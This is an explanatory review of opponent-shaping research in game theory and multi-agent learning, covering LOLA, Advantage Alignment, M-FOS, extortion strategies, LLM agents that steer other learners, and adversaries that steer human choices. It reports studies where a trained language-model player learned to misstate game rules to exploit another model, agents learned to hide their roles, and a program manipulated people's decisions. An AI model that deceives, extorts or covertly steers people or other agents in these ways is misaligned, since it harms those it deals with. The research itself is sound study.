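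An observer can test for this by dividing play into blocks of, say, 50 rounds. In a random half of the blocks, the observer acts on the forecasts. In the others, the observer records the forecasts but chooses moves by tossing a coin. If the problem is a shortage of data, the forecasts should be about equally poor in both kinds of block. Suppose instead that they are right in 65% of 200 coin-toss rounds but in only 48% of 200 rounds in which the observer acts on them. The gap of 17 percentage points is about three and a half times its standard error, so acting on the forecasts probably makes them less accurate.

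Confident forecasts should be checked separately. A good model's 80% forecasts come true more often than its 55% forecasts when the opponent doesn't respond to the observer. The reverse may be true when the opponent anticipates the observer, because the observer's own move is easiest to guess when the forecast is strong.

The limit on prediction is most likely to matter in games like tax audits or penalty kicks, where at least one player always wants to do something the other doesn't expect. An observer who knows the payoffs can check for this before play begins. In such a game, the observer may do better to stop forecasting individual moves and randomize, using probabilities that are safe against any opponent. In matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, however well the other player predicts.

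## Allowing for the other player's next learning step

It is often easier to predict which way another player will adjust than what they will do next. A firm that would earn more by cutting its output will probably cut it, even if nobody can say by how much or when. An observer who knows this can choose a strategy partly for the adjustment it will cause. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. It assumes that the other player is a naive learner, who adjusts their strategy to improve their own payoff while treating everyone else's as fixed. The observer works out the naive learner's next adjustment and looks for a strategy that will do well after it.

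### Deriving the correction

Let a and b be the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. A naive learner usually follows the gradient, which means changing b a little in whichever direction raises V₂. The next step is

Δb = η ∂V₂/∂b

where η is the step size. The observer wants to do well after this step, so the payoff to maximise is V₁(a, b + Δb). For a small step, this is approximately

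V₁(a, b) + Δb · ∂V₁/∂b

The observer now asks how this quantity changes with a. The first part gives the ordinary gradient. The second part also changes, because the other player's step depends on a. The observer therefore moves a in proportion to

∂V₁/∂a + η (∂V₁/∂b)(∂²V₂/∂a∂b)

The second term, LOLA's correction, has three factors. The derivative ∂V₁/∂b measures how much the observer gains when b rises. The cross derivative ∂²V₂/∂a∂b measures how much a rise in a strengthens the other player's incentive to raise b. The step size η converts that incentive into a change in b. The product of the last two factors estimates the response db/da over one learning step, so the correction estimates the second-order effect that a fixed-opponent model leaves out.

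The published rule omits one more term, Δb · ∂²V₁/∂a∂b. This term accounts for how the other player's step may change the observer's best strategy, even if the observer can't influence that step. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on influence, but some later versions restore it.

### One firm that leads, or two

The two firms from earlier produce a and b units and sell at a price of 12 − a − b. The first firm's ordinary gradient is 12 − 2a − b. The firm's profit falls by a for each extra unit the rival produces, and each extra unit of its own lowers the rival's incentive to produce by 1. The correction is therefore η × (−a) × (−1) = ηa.

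At the equilibrium of 4 units each, the ordinary gradient is zero, so two naive learners keep their output unchanged and earn 16 each. But a LOLA firm's gradient includes a correction of 4η, which is positive, so the firm produces more to make its rival cut back.

If η is 0.5, a single step in this game takes the rival to its best response, since b + 0.5(12 − a − 2b) = (12 − a)/2. The LOLA firm then settles at 6 units and its naive rival at 3, and they earn 18 and 9. Six units is also the best output against a rival who fully adjusts.

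If both firms use LOLA with the same step size, each stops changing its output when 12 − 2a − b + 0.5a = 0. With equal outputs, each firm produces 4.8 units, the price is 2.4 and each earns a profit of 11.52. The table lists the first firm's profit first.

| | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is naive | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm uses LOLA | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The choice between learning rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with LOLA whatever the other uses, but both would earn more if neither used it. Allowing for the rival's adaptation helps one firm because the rival gives way. When both firms do it, each expands in the expectation that the other will give way, and neither does so enough. (Their customers benefit, because the price falls from 4 to 2.4.)

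Restoring the omitted term makes the outcome worse for the firms. Each firm then behaves exactly as if the other will fully adjust, so both produce 6 units, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing.

### The original results

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA players cooperate with each other. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. A strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives average payoffs per round when the players knew each other's strategies and could calculate the gradients exactly.

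| Players | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In 50 training runs, LOLA pairs matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When the players had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs matched it only 66% of the time, and their average payoff fell to −1.17.

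LOLA has such a different effect here because these strategies can respond to the other player's last move. If the observer cooperates more often after the other player has cooperated, cooperation becomes more rewarding for the other player, and the observer gains when the other player cooperates more. Both factors in the correction are positive, so the correction pushes the observer towards reciprocity. In the duopoly, each firm chooses only a quantity, so it can reduce its rival's output only by increasing its own.

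LOLA therefore has no built-in tendency to cooperate. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) make this point in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* and apply the same one-step calculation to an outside planner, who hands out rewards and fines to maximise the players' total payoff. The planner chooses them by predicting how they will change each player's next learning step. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, players who otherwise failed to reach mutual cooperation learned to cooperate. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to fining defection once defection was rare, because fines that seldom apply cost little. Cooperation survived after the planner left in some of the games but needed continued intervention in others.

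### Estimating the other player's strategy

The formula needs the other player's current strategy, which the observer can usually infer only from their moves. Foerster and colleagues use the parameters that make the observed moves most probable. If a strategy depends only on the last round, this amounts to counting, as in the earlier coin-toss test. The observer puts the resulting frequencies into the formula as if they were the true probabilities, and keeps refitting them to recent moves because the other player is learning.

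Estimating the other player's parameters from their moves is harder when that player is a neural network, because many different parameter settings produce the same moves. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with estimated parameters in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA players who could read each other's parameters learned to take their own colour about 80% of the time. Those who had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time, so the method still worked but lost much of its benefit.

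The observer also has to know the other player's payoffs, which determine the cross derivative. These payoffs can be inferred only indirectly from observed moves, using the methods for inferring goals described earlier. A mistake about them can reverse the correction. For example, if customers used the two firms' products together, the second firm would want to produce more when the first expanded, not less.

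### Misjudging the step size

The observer must also assume a value for η. In the duopoly, a LOLA firm facing a naive rival settles at an output of 6/(1.5 − η), and the rival settles at its best response to that output.

| Step size the LOLA firm assumes | Its output | Rival's output | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.53 | 14.88 |
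| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overestimating the rival's response hurts a firm more than underestimating it. A firm that assumes a step of 0.75 loses everything it gained by using LOLA, and one that assumes a step of 1 floods the market.

The firm could measure the step size by watching the rival adjust. Suppose it raises its output to 6 while the rival is producing 4, and the rival cuts back to 3.8. The rival's gradient was 12 − 6 − 8 = −2 and its output changed by −0.2, so its step size is 0.1. But a LOLA firm that uses this correct value earns only 16.53, because the rival keeps adjusting until it reaches its best response and LOLA accounts for only the first step. To earn 18, the firm has to assume five times the rival's actual step size.

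*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this focus on immediate effects as one of LOLA's main limitations, along with noisy derivatives and the need to know how the other player learns. Other methods plan over the other player's entire training, as the next section describes.

### When each player thinks the other is naive

Two LOLA players each wrongly assume that the other is naive. An obvious remedy is to add another level of reasoning. If a naive learner is level 0 and a LOLA player is level 1, a level-2 player assumes that the other uses LOLA. The table shows where two firms at the same level end up if they assume a step of 0.5 and include the omitted term.

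| Level of both firms | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 17.28 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 17.11 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

A level-2 firm expects its rival to move toward 6 units regardless of what the level-2 firm does, so it holds back. When both firms hold back, they earn more than at the equilibrium, but only because each is wrong about the other. A level-3 firm expects its rival to hold back, so it expands again. As the levels rise, these swings shrink and the outputs approach 4. In the original prisoner's dilemma experiments, moving up from LOLA to level 2 lowered a player's payoff against a LOLA player from −1.04 to −1.17.

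*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that the swings don't always shrink. In one test game, the tandem game, two riders on one bicycle face opposite ways and each would rather pedal forwards. With a step size of 0.1, the mismatch between what the players assumed and what they did almost disappeared by the sixth level, but with a step size of 1, it was about a thousand times larger at the sixth level than at the first.

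Their method, consistent LOLA, avoids climbing the levels. It looks for a pair of learning rules, f₁ and f₂, such that each is the right response to the other:

f₁ = η ∂/∂a V₁(a, b + f₂)

f₂ = η ∂/∂b V₂(a + f₁, b)

Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation. In the duopoly with a step of 0.5, one solution is for each firm to move straight to 4 units, whatever the other produces. Neither firm can then influence the other, so neither has a reason to expand.

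This result depends on the step size. With a step of 0.25, a consistent pair of firms settles at 4.2 units and earns 15.12 each, more than the 13.50 they would earn with LOLA but less than the 16 they would earn as naive learners. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can also move players away from equilibria, an effect researchers had suspected came from LOLA's inconsistent assumptions. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, consistent LOLA worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. It didn't learn tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the players' total payoff was close to the best possible.

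### Keeping equilibria stable

Ordinary gradient learners stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, because every player's gradient is zero there. LOLA's correction may not be zero at that point, so LOLA players can move away from it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this behaviour "arrogant", since each player pushes ahead and expects the other to comply. They used the tandem game to show that it can leave both players worse off at any step size. With a step of 0.1, two LOLA riders who pedal equally hard each end up with a loss of 0.44, while naive learners would have a loss of zero.

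One way to prevent this is to forecast the other player's next step but treat it as given. Letcher and colleagues call this LookAhead. It keeps the term that LOLA omits and drops the correction. LookAhead preserves equilibria but gives up any influence over the other player. A LookAhead firm facing a naive rival ends up at 4 units and earns 16, because a rival at equilibrium has no next step to forecast. To earn 18, the firm has to recognise that its own choices can cause the rival to take a step.

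Stable opponent shaping combines the two. It starts with LookAhead and adds the correction multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. Two rules set p at each step:

- If the correction pulls against LookAhead, p must be small enough that the combined move still goes broadly in LookAhead's direction.
- When all the players' ordinary gradients are small, as they are near an equilibrium, p shrinks with the square of their size.

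Letcher and colleagues proved that players using these rules will converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. Two firms that start near 4 units each would return there and earn 16 each. But a single firm using the rules would give up the 18 it could earn against a naive rival, because at outputs of 6 and 3 LookAhead pushes it to produce less, and the first rule prevents the correction from overriding that.

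The method loses less performance in the prisoner's dilemma, where it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did. Two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium, so the correction only has to steer them to those strategies, without having to keep them at strategies they would otherwise leave.

### When the same strategy has different parameters

The effect of a gradient step also depends on which parameter represents the player's strategy. Suppose the other player cooperates half the time, and their payoff would rise by 1 point per unit increase in that probability. If the parameter is the probability itself, a step of size 0.1 raises it from 50% to 60%. Neural networks usually work with something closer to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The same step size applied to the log-odds raises the probability only to 50.6%. For a player who cooperates 95% of the time, the change would be about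 440 times smaller with log-odds than with the probability as the parameter.

The two descriptions represent the same game and the same behaviour, yet LOLA predicts very different responses for each and so produces different strategies. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues proposed proximal LOLA, which fixes this by limiting how much the player's behaviour changes at each step instead of how much the parameters change. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes proximal LOLA as making LOLA independent of the choice of parameters.

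### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's cross derivative needs an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, that would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Duque and colleagues' method avoids calculating it by assuming instead that the other player tries to maximise their payoff and is more likely to choose a move the more they expect to earn from it. The observer can then influence the other player's choices by changing what those choices lead to.

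The method works with advantages. A move's advantage is how much better it is for a player than what that player would earn on average from the same position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage to the player who makes it, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t)

The sum covers all earlier rounds k. The discount factor γ gives less weight to rounds further in the past, β measures how closely the other player's choices follow their expected payoffs, and A₂(t) is the advantage of the current moves to the other player.

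The formula multiplies how well things have gone for the observer so far by how good the observer's current move is for the other player. The observer therefore becomes more likely to help the other player after doing well, and more likely to hurt them after doing badly. This follows from the assumption about how the other player chooses. Rewarding someone after they have treated you well raises the value of treating you well, so they do it more often.

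Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the observer and +2 for the other player, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If the only earlier round had an advantage of +1 for the observer, the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.12, and the observer learns to cooperate more in this situation. If the earlier round had an advantage of −1, the total is −2.12 and the observer learns to cooperate less. Training on many such cases produces something like tit-for-tat, as Duque and colleagues found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

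The calculation uses only first derivatives of the observer's own strategy. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's correction can be rewritten as a similar product of the two players' advantages. Unlike LOLA's correction, the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it wouldn't push the two firms away from 4 units each.

The method can also handle more than two players. Duque and colleagues tested it in a simulated orchard shared by seven players, where apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five players used the trained strategy and two took as many apples as they could. The trained players scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a specially trained exploiter, while the best alternative method scored 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, as the benchmark contest requires, so they don't show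 how reliably the method succeeds.

### Learning or simulating the other player's updates

All these methods assume something specific about how the other player learns. An observer can instead learn this from examples. In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) had their program repeatedly play against a learning opponent, each time from the opponent's first attempts until it stopped improving. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then learned to predict the opponent's moves. The network updates a summary of the opponent after each game, so the summary changes as the opponent learns.

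They tested it in a game where a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a target. Tracking the opponent's learning made the predictions more accurate and more stable than those of a similar model that left it out, and better predictions led to better play. The network doesn't need to be given the opponent's learning rule. But the experiments included only one kind of opponent, so they don't show how well the network would predict someone who learns differently.

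A program can also simulate how its opponent might improve. The program in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), first learns how the game works and fits a level-0 model to the opponent's observed moves. It then searches the simulated game for the opponent's best replies to the program's current strategy, and trains a level-1 model on those replies. It can repeat this for higher levels. Because the real opponent's level is unknown, the program mixes the models, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that better predicted recent moves.

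In the duopoly, suppose the observer has just raised output to 6. A level-0 model predicts that the rival will stay at 4, and a level-1 model predicts 3. The observer considers the two models equally likely, and the rival's output fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rival then produces 3.2, the probability of level 1 rises to 77%, and the observer should expect about 3.2 next time as well.

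Yu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated football game, where the program played goalkeeper against a range of unfamiliar shooters. The table shows how often the program won.

| Method | Fixed shooters | Naive learners | Shooters who model the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated opponent updates | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
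| A version of LOLA | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |

Against fixed shooters, the level-0 model alone did about as well as the full mixture, so the simulation helped only when the opponent was learning or reasoning. LOLA's poor results are weak evidence of how well it can influence others, because the test rewarded quick adaptation to unfamiliar opponents in a zero-sum game, where the players can't both gain by cooperating.

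Both methods mainly help a program keep up with an opponent who changes. Like LookAhead, a program that predicts the opponent's next move and responds to it may never consider a strategy that succeeds only because it changes what the opponent learns.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Advantage Alignment has made it practical to train large language models to account for this kind of influence. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several models, each to maximise its own reward. The models became greedy in all three test games, including games they had at first played fairly cooperatively.

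In one of the games, two players talk and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and chance decides who values them more in each round. Both players do best over time if they always give the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Training | Against itself | Against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
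| Rewarded for the players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The players trained on total rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy players took advantage of them. Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but was almost as hard to exploit as a greedy player. It earned 44.9 against the unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1, so it wasn't simply generous.

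Piche and colleagues then trained new players to earn as much as they could against a fixed opponent. The new player facing GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to a low level of reasoning, learned to misstate the rules about who valued the coins more, and its rewards rose at the other's expense. When the opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new player learned to cooperate. Since the new player was pursuing only its own reward, its cooperation is the clearest sign that the method influences other learners.

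Training was less reliable than the averages suggest. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another family of models and the same settings broke down. In a second bargaining game, training with the formula ended in greedy play unless the model also practised against its own earlier versions. During training, the method needs the other player's advantages, which a competitor would rarely reveal, but the trained model doesn't need them to play.

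Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk over 100 years. Companies trained with this method ended with more total wealth than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and spent less on reducing emissions to reach the same final level of risk. But individual and collective interests barely conflicted under the simulation's original settings, so the researchers created a dilemma by making spending on reducing emissions 70 times more effective. The result is therefore more a test of the learning method than a forecast for climate policy.

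Other recent work tries to influence the other player's beliefs rather than their parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games in which players have secret roles. Suppose another player thinks there is a 50% chance that you are an ally, and you make a move that allies make 80% of the time and enemies 40%. Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 67%. The method calculates how a small change in your strategy would alter such estimates over several moves, and how that would affect your payoff. LOLA fits the same general formula, with the other player's parameters in place of their beliefs. However, a belief about two possible roles is a single number, which is much easier to track.

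With this method, an agent learns to reveal or hide its role depending on which earns more reward, without being rewarded directly for honesty or deception. The method outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier method that explicitly rewarded deception, with the largest gains in games where players had mixed motives. It assumes that the other players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond to each role in a fixed way. Looking more moves ahead captures more of a strategy's influence, but errors in the estimated beliefs build up with each additional move.

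## Influencing a learner over many rounds

In the duopoly, a LOLA firm that knew its rival's true step size still earned less than the 18 it could have, because it planned only one step ahead. To earn 18, the firm has to plan for everything its rival will learn over the rest of the game.

Suppose both firms produce 4 units, and the first raises its output to 6 and keeps it there. With a step size of 0.1, the rival cuts its output to 3.8 units, then to 3.64, and gradually approaches its best response of 3. The first firm's profit falls from 16 to 12 in the first round but rises above 16 again by the sixth, and after 15 rounds the firm has earned more in total than it would have by staying at 4. If the firm knows when the game will end, it can earn still more by cutting its output to 4.5 in the last round. With the rival at about 3 units, its profit in that round is about 20.25, and the rival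 has no time left to respond.

The rival's output has become part of the firm's environment, like the fish stock for a fishing fleet. The firm's actions today affect the conditions it faces later. This is an ordinary planning problem, so a program can tackle it with standard reinforcement learning.

### A game made of games

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, turned this idea into a general method, M-FOS. They place an ordinary repeated game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, inside a larger "meta-game". Each round of the meta-game is one complete inner game:

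- The state is the pair of strategies that the two players currently use.
- The shaper's action is its choice of strategy for the next inner game.
- The reward is the shaper's total payoff in that inner game.

The other player then updates their strategy with their own learning rule, producing the next state. If strategies depend only on the last round, each consists of five probabilities, so the shaper's program takes in ten numbers, five for each player, and returns five. It repeats this 100 times and is trained to increase the total reward over all 100 inner games.

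LOLA needs the formula for the other player's update in order to differentiate it. M-FOS doesn't need the formula, because the update happens inside the environment. The program tries different ways of choosing strategies and keeps those that lead to higher totals. A genetic algorithm, one of the two training methods Lu and colleagues used, makes random changes to the program and keeps the best version. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains that if the shaper can't see the other player's strategy, the record of past games can replace it in the state.

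The drawback is that training the shaper requires thousands of trials, each consisting of the other player's whole course of learning. A simulation can restart the other player as often as necessary, but a firm can't restart a real competitor.

The table shows average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The game's payoffs are the same as in the original LOLA experiments, where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

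| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS player | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned only −1.30 against the same naive learner. The naive learner's −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between demanding strategies and plain defection. The learner took only a small step after each game, so its strategy was always a little out of date.

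The result against LOLA is less reliable, because the table shows the better of the two training methods. The other method scored −1.03 against LOLA, about the payoff for mutual cooperation. Both methods exploited the naive learner.

In matching pennies, M-FOS won about 60% of rounds against a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it away from playing heads and tails equally often. LOLA settled close to the equilibrium and won barely more than half. Researchers are still looking for better ways to influence learners, as in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026).

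### Extortion

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a player who sees M-FOS's next strategy and calculates the best response before each game. This player's response is never out of date, so switching back and forth no longer works. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using something close to an extortion strategy. Press and Dyson (2012) had discovered extortion strategies mathematically ten years earlier in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

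One of their examples uses the payoffs from the first section, where each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The table shows how likely the extortioner is to cooperate after each outcome. In the last column, a player's gain is the number of points they get above the 1 from mutual defection.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Extortioner's gain minus three times the other's gain |
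|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner must stop cooperating as often as they start, give or take one. They stop after 2/13 of the rounds in which both cooperated and after half of those in which only they did. They start after 7/26 of the rounds in which only the other player cooperated. If these three kinds of round make up shares x, y and z of the game, then 2x/13 + y/2 = 7z/26, or

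4x + 13y = 7z

The numbers 4, 13 and 7 also appear in the last column of the table, so the column averages zero whatever the other player does. The extortioner's average gain is therefore always three times the other player's.

If the other player always defects, both earn 1. If the other player cooperates in a random half of rounds, they earn 1.52 and the extortioner earns 2.56. If they always cooperate, they earn 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73. The other player does better the more they cooperate, so someone who adjusts to improve their own payoff will end up with the unequal split. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extortioner who demanded five times their gain, and all of them ended up cooperating fully. They did not prove that this always happens. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the other player, because the relation between the two gains holds for strategies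 with any length of memory.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, but keeps the two players' gains equal. The larger the share an extortioner demands, the less incentive the other player has to cooperate. As that share grows without limit, the most the extortioner can earn approaches 4.33 and the most the other player can earn approaches 1, where the other player has no reason to cooperate.

A player who realises that the extortioner might change strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, as a responder in the ultimatum game can refuse an ungenerous offer. The player then loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73, so the extortioner may settle for less. But if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and stopped watching, refusing only loses the player points.

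Extortion also fails against other extortioners. If each player's gain must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so two players with this fixed strategy earn 1 each. A population of extortioners would therefore do badly, which fits the argument of *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012).

### From extortion to cooperation

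Two players with fixed extortion strategies end up defecting against each other, but two players who are still learning may not. Each finds that it scores higher by cooperating a little more, so each can draw the other towards cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* to explain how self-interested, learning-aware players come to cooperate. These players first learn to extort naive learners, and when they meet each other, their attempts at extortion make both more cooperative.

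That account needs two kinds of player, naive learners who update often and shapers who update slowly. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that the same program can be both. They used sequence models, neural networks that predict what comes next from everything so far. Such a model can change its behaviour during a game as the record grows, without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The parameters change only between batches of games, so the model adapts quickly within a game and slowly across games.

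The models played 100-round prisoner's dilemma games. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each model played half of its games against another learning model and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the models which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out from the moves.

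Weis and colleagues trained the models in two ways. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, the model was initially trained to predict moves and rewards from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. It then chose its own moves partly by simulating the next 15 rounds, and was retrained on the resulting games. The models learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

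To find out why, the researchers separated the process into three steps:

1. **Inference.** They trained a model only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and move to a best response.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to exploit the frozen model's adaptation and took the larger share of the rewards.
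3. **Cooperation.** They let two of the extorting models play and learn from each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and training then reinforced the change across games.

The extorting model that used simulation scored about 0.9 a round, slightly less than it would have scored under mutual cooperation. The one trained by standard reinforcement learning scored about 1.25, apparently with a more complicated strategy. The third step was less reliable with standard training, since some pairs moved towards cooperation but later returned to defection.

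Two further experiments, each of which removed one part of the set-up, both ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told the models at the start whether they faced another learner and, if not, which fixed strategy they faced, so the models did not need to learn this from their opponent's moves. In the other, the models played only against another learner, so they would have gained little from developing that ability.

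Inferring the opponent's strategy during play is useful because it lets a player respond differently to an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and someone who always defects. But if a player's behaviour depends on what they infer from your moves, you can change it by changing your moves, so their inference makes db/da from the first section larger. A player who always defects can't be extorted, but also misses every chance to cooperate.

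Training against fixed strategies may make a model especially easy to extort. A fixed strategy never relents, so the model learns that holding out doesn't help. In the record of a single game, an extortioner who would relent if the model held out may look the same as a fixed strategy.

### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model can steer another's training. Two copies of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, to raise its total reward. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which gave it indirect evidence of how its opponent was changing.

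The experiments included chicken and the stag hunt. In chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but both lose badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
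| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper helped its opponent when doing so benefited the shaper, and exploited the opponent otherwise. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time ended up with almost nothing. Giving a naive learner a similar summary of past play did not produce these effects, so the advantage came from training over the longer horizon.

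These extreme results partly reflect how poorly the opponent learned. The opponent could have earned 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and about zero in matching pennies by choosing at random. M-FOS gained far less against its naive learner in matching pennies. A larger model might be harder to steer, or better at steering others. The players also chose from two fixed moves and couldn't talk.

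### Simulating an opponent in a negotiation

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a buyer and a seller negotiate repeatedly, exchanging up to ten messages each time. The buyer will pay up to 63, the seller's cost is 43, and neither knows the other's limit. Before each message, the program generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the conversation for each draft, using a second language model, given the earlier negotiations, as the opponent. The program sends the draft with the best simulated outcome, without changing any model's parameters.

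The table shows how much several methods changed the buyer's average reward compared with the same model without any of them. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also see the earlier negotiations.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | +2.0 | −0.4 | not available |
| A model scores the drafts | +0.7 | +4.1 | −1.8 |
| Simulation within the model's own reasoning | 0.0 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
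| Separate simulated opponent | +3.0 | +10.0 | +4.8 |

The separate opponent model did best in all three cases, although for Claude its lead over longer reasoning was within the margin of error. Simply showing a model the earlier negotiations usually wasn't enough. When two Gemini models bargained 20 times, their results mostly stayed at their starting level.

Liu and colleagues also proved that errors in the opponent model add up no faster than linearly. If the model's predictions are off by at most 2 percentage points at each of the opponent's five turns, the estimated value of a plan is off by at most 10% of the maximum reward.

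The method is a form of fictitious play, because the simulated opponent imitates the real one's average behaviour so far. It therefore accounts for how the opponent will answer an offer in this negotiation, but not for what they will learn from the offer before the next negotiation. A buyer would need M-FOS's longer planning horizon to reject a fair price today so that the seller learns to open lower tomorrow.

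In another of their games, each player starts with 25 units of a good they value at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of a good they value at 2.5 per unit. The other player values the two goods in reverse, so a full exchange would raise their joint wealth from 50 to 150. Joint wealth was highest when both players used the simulation method. Better predictions can help both sides when there are large gains from trade to find, even if neither is trying to change how the other learns.

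### Steering people

People's learning can be steered in much the same way. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict how people choose and learn. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence that network, and tested the adversary on new people. They used the network for training because no human volunteer would sit through the thousands of practice runs the adversary needed.

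In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they won a small reward. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would give a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. People still chose the square it favoured 70% of the time. It assigned that square's rewards when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose that one. For example, if someone tended to abandon the other square after one failure, the adversary put a reward there right after a failure.

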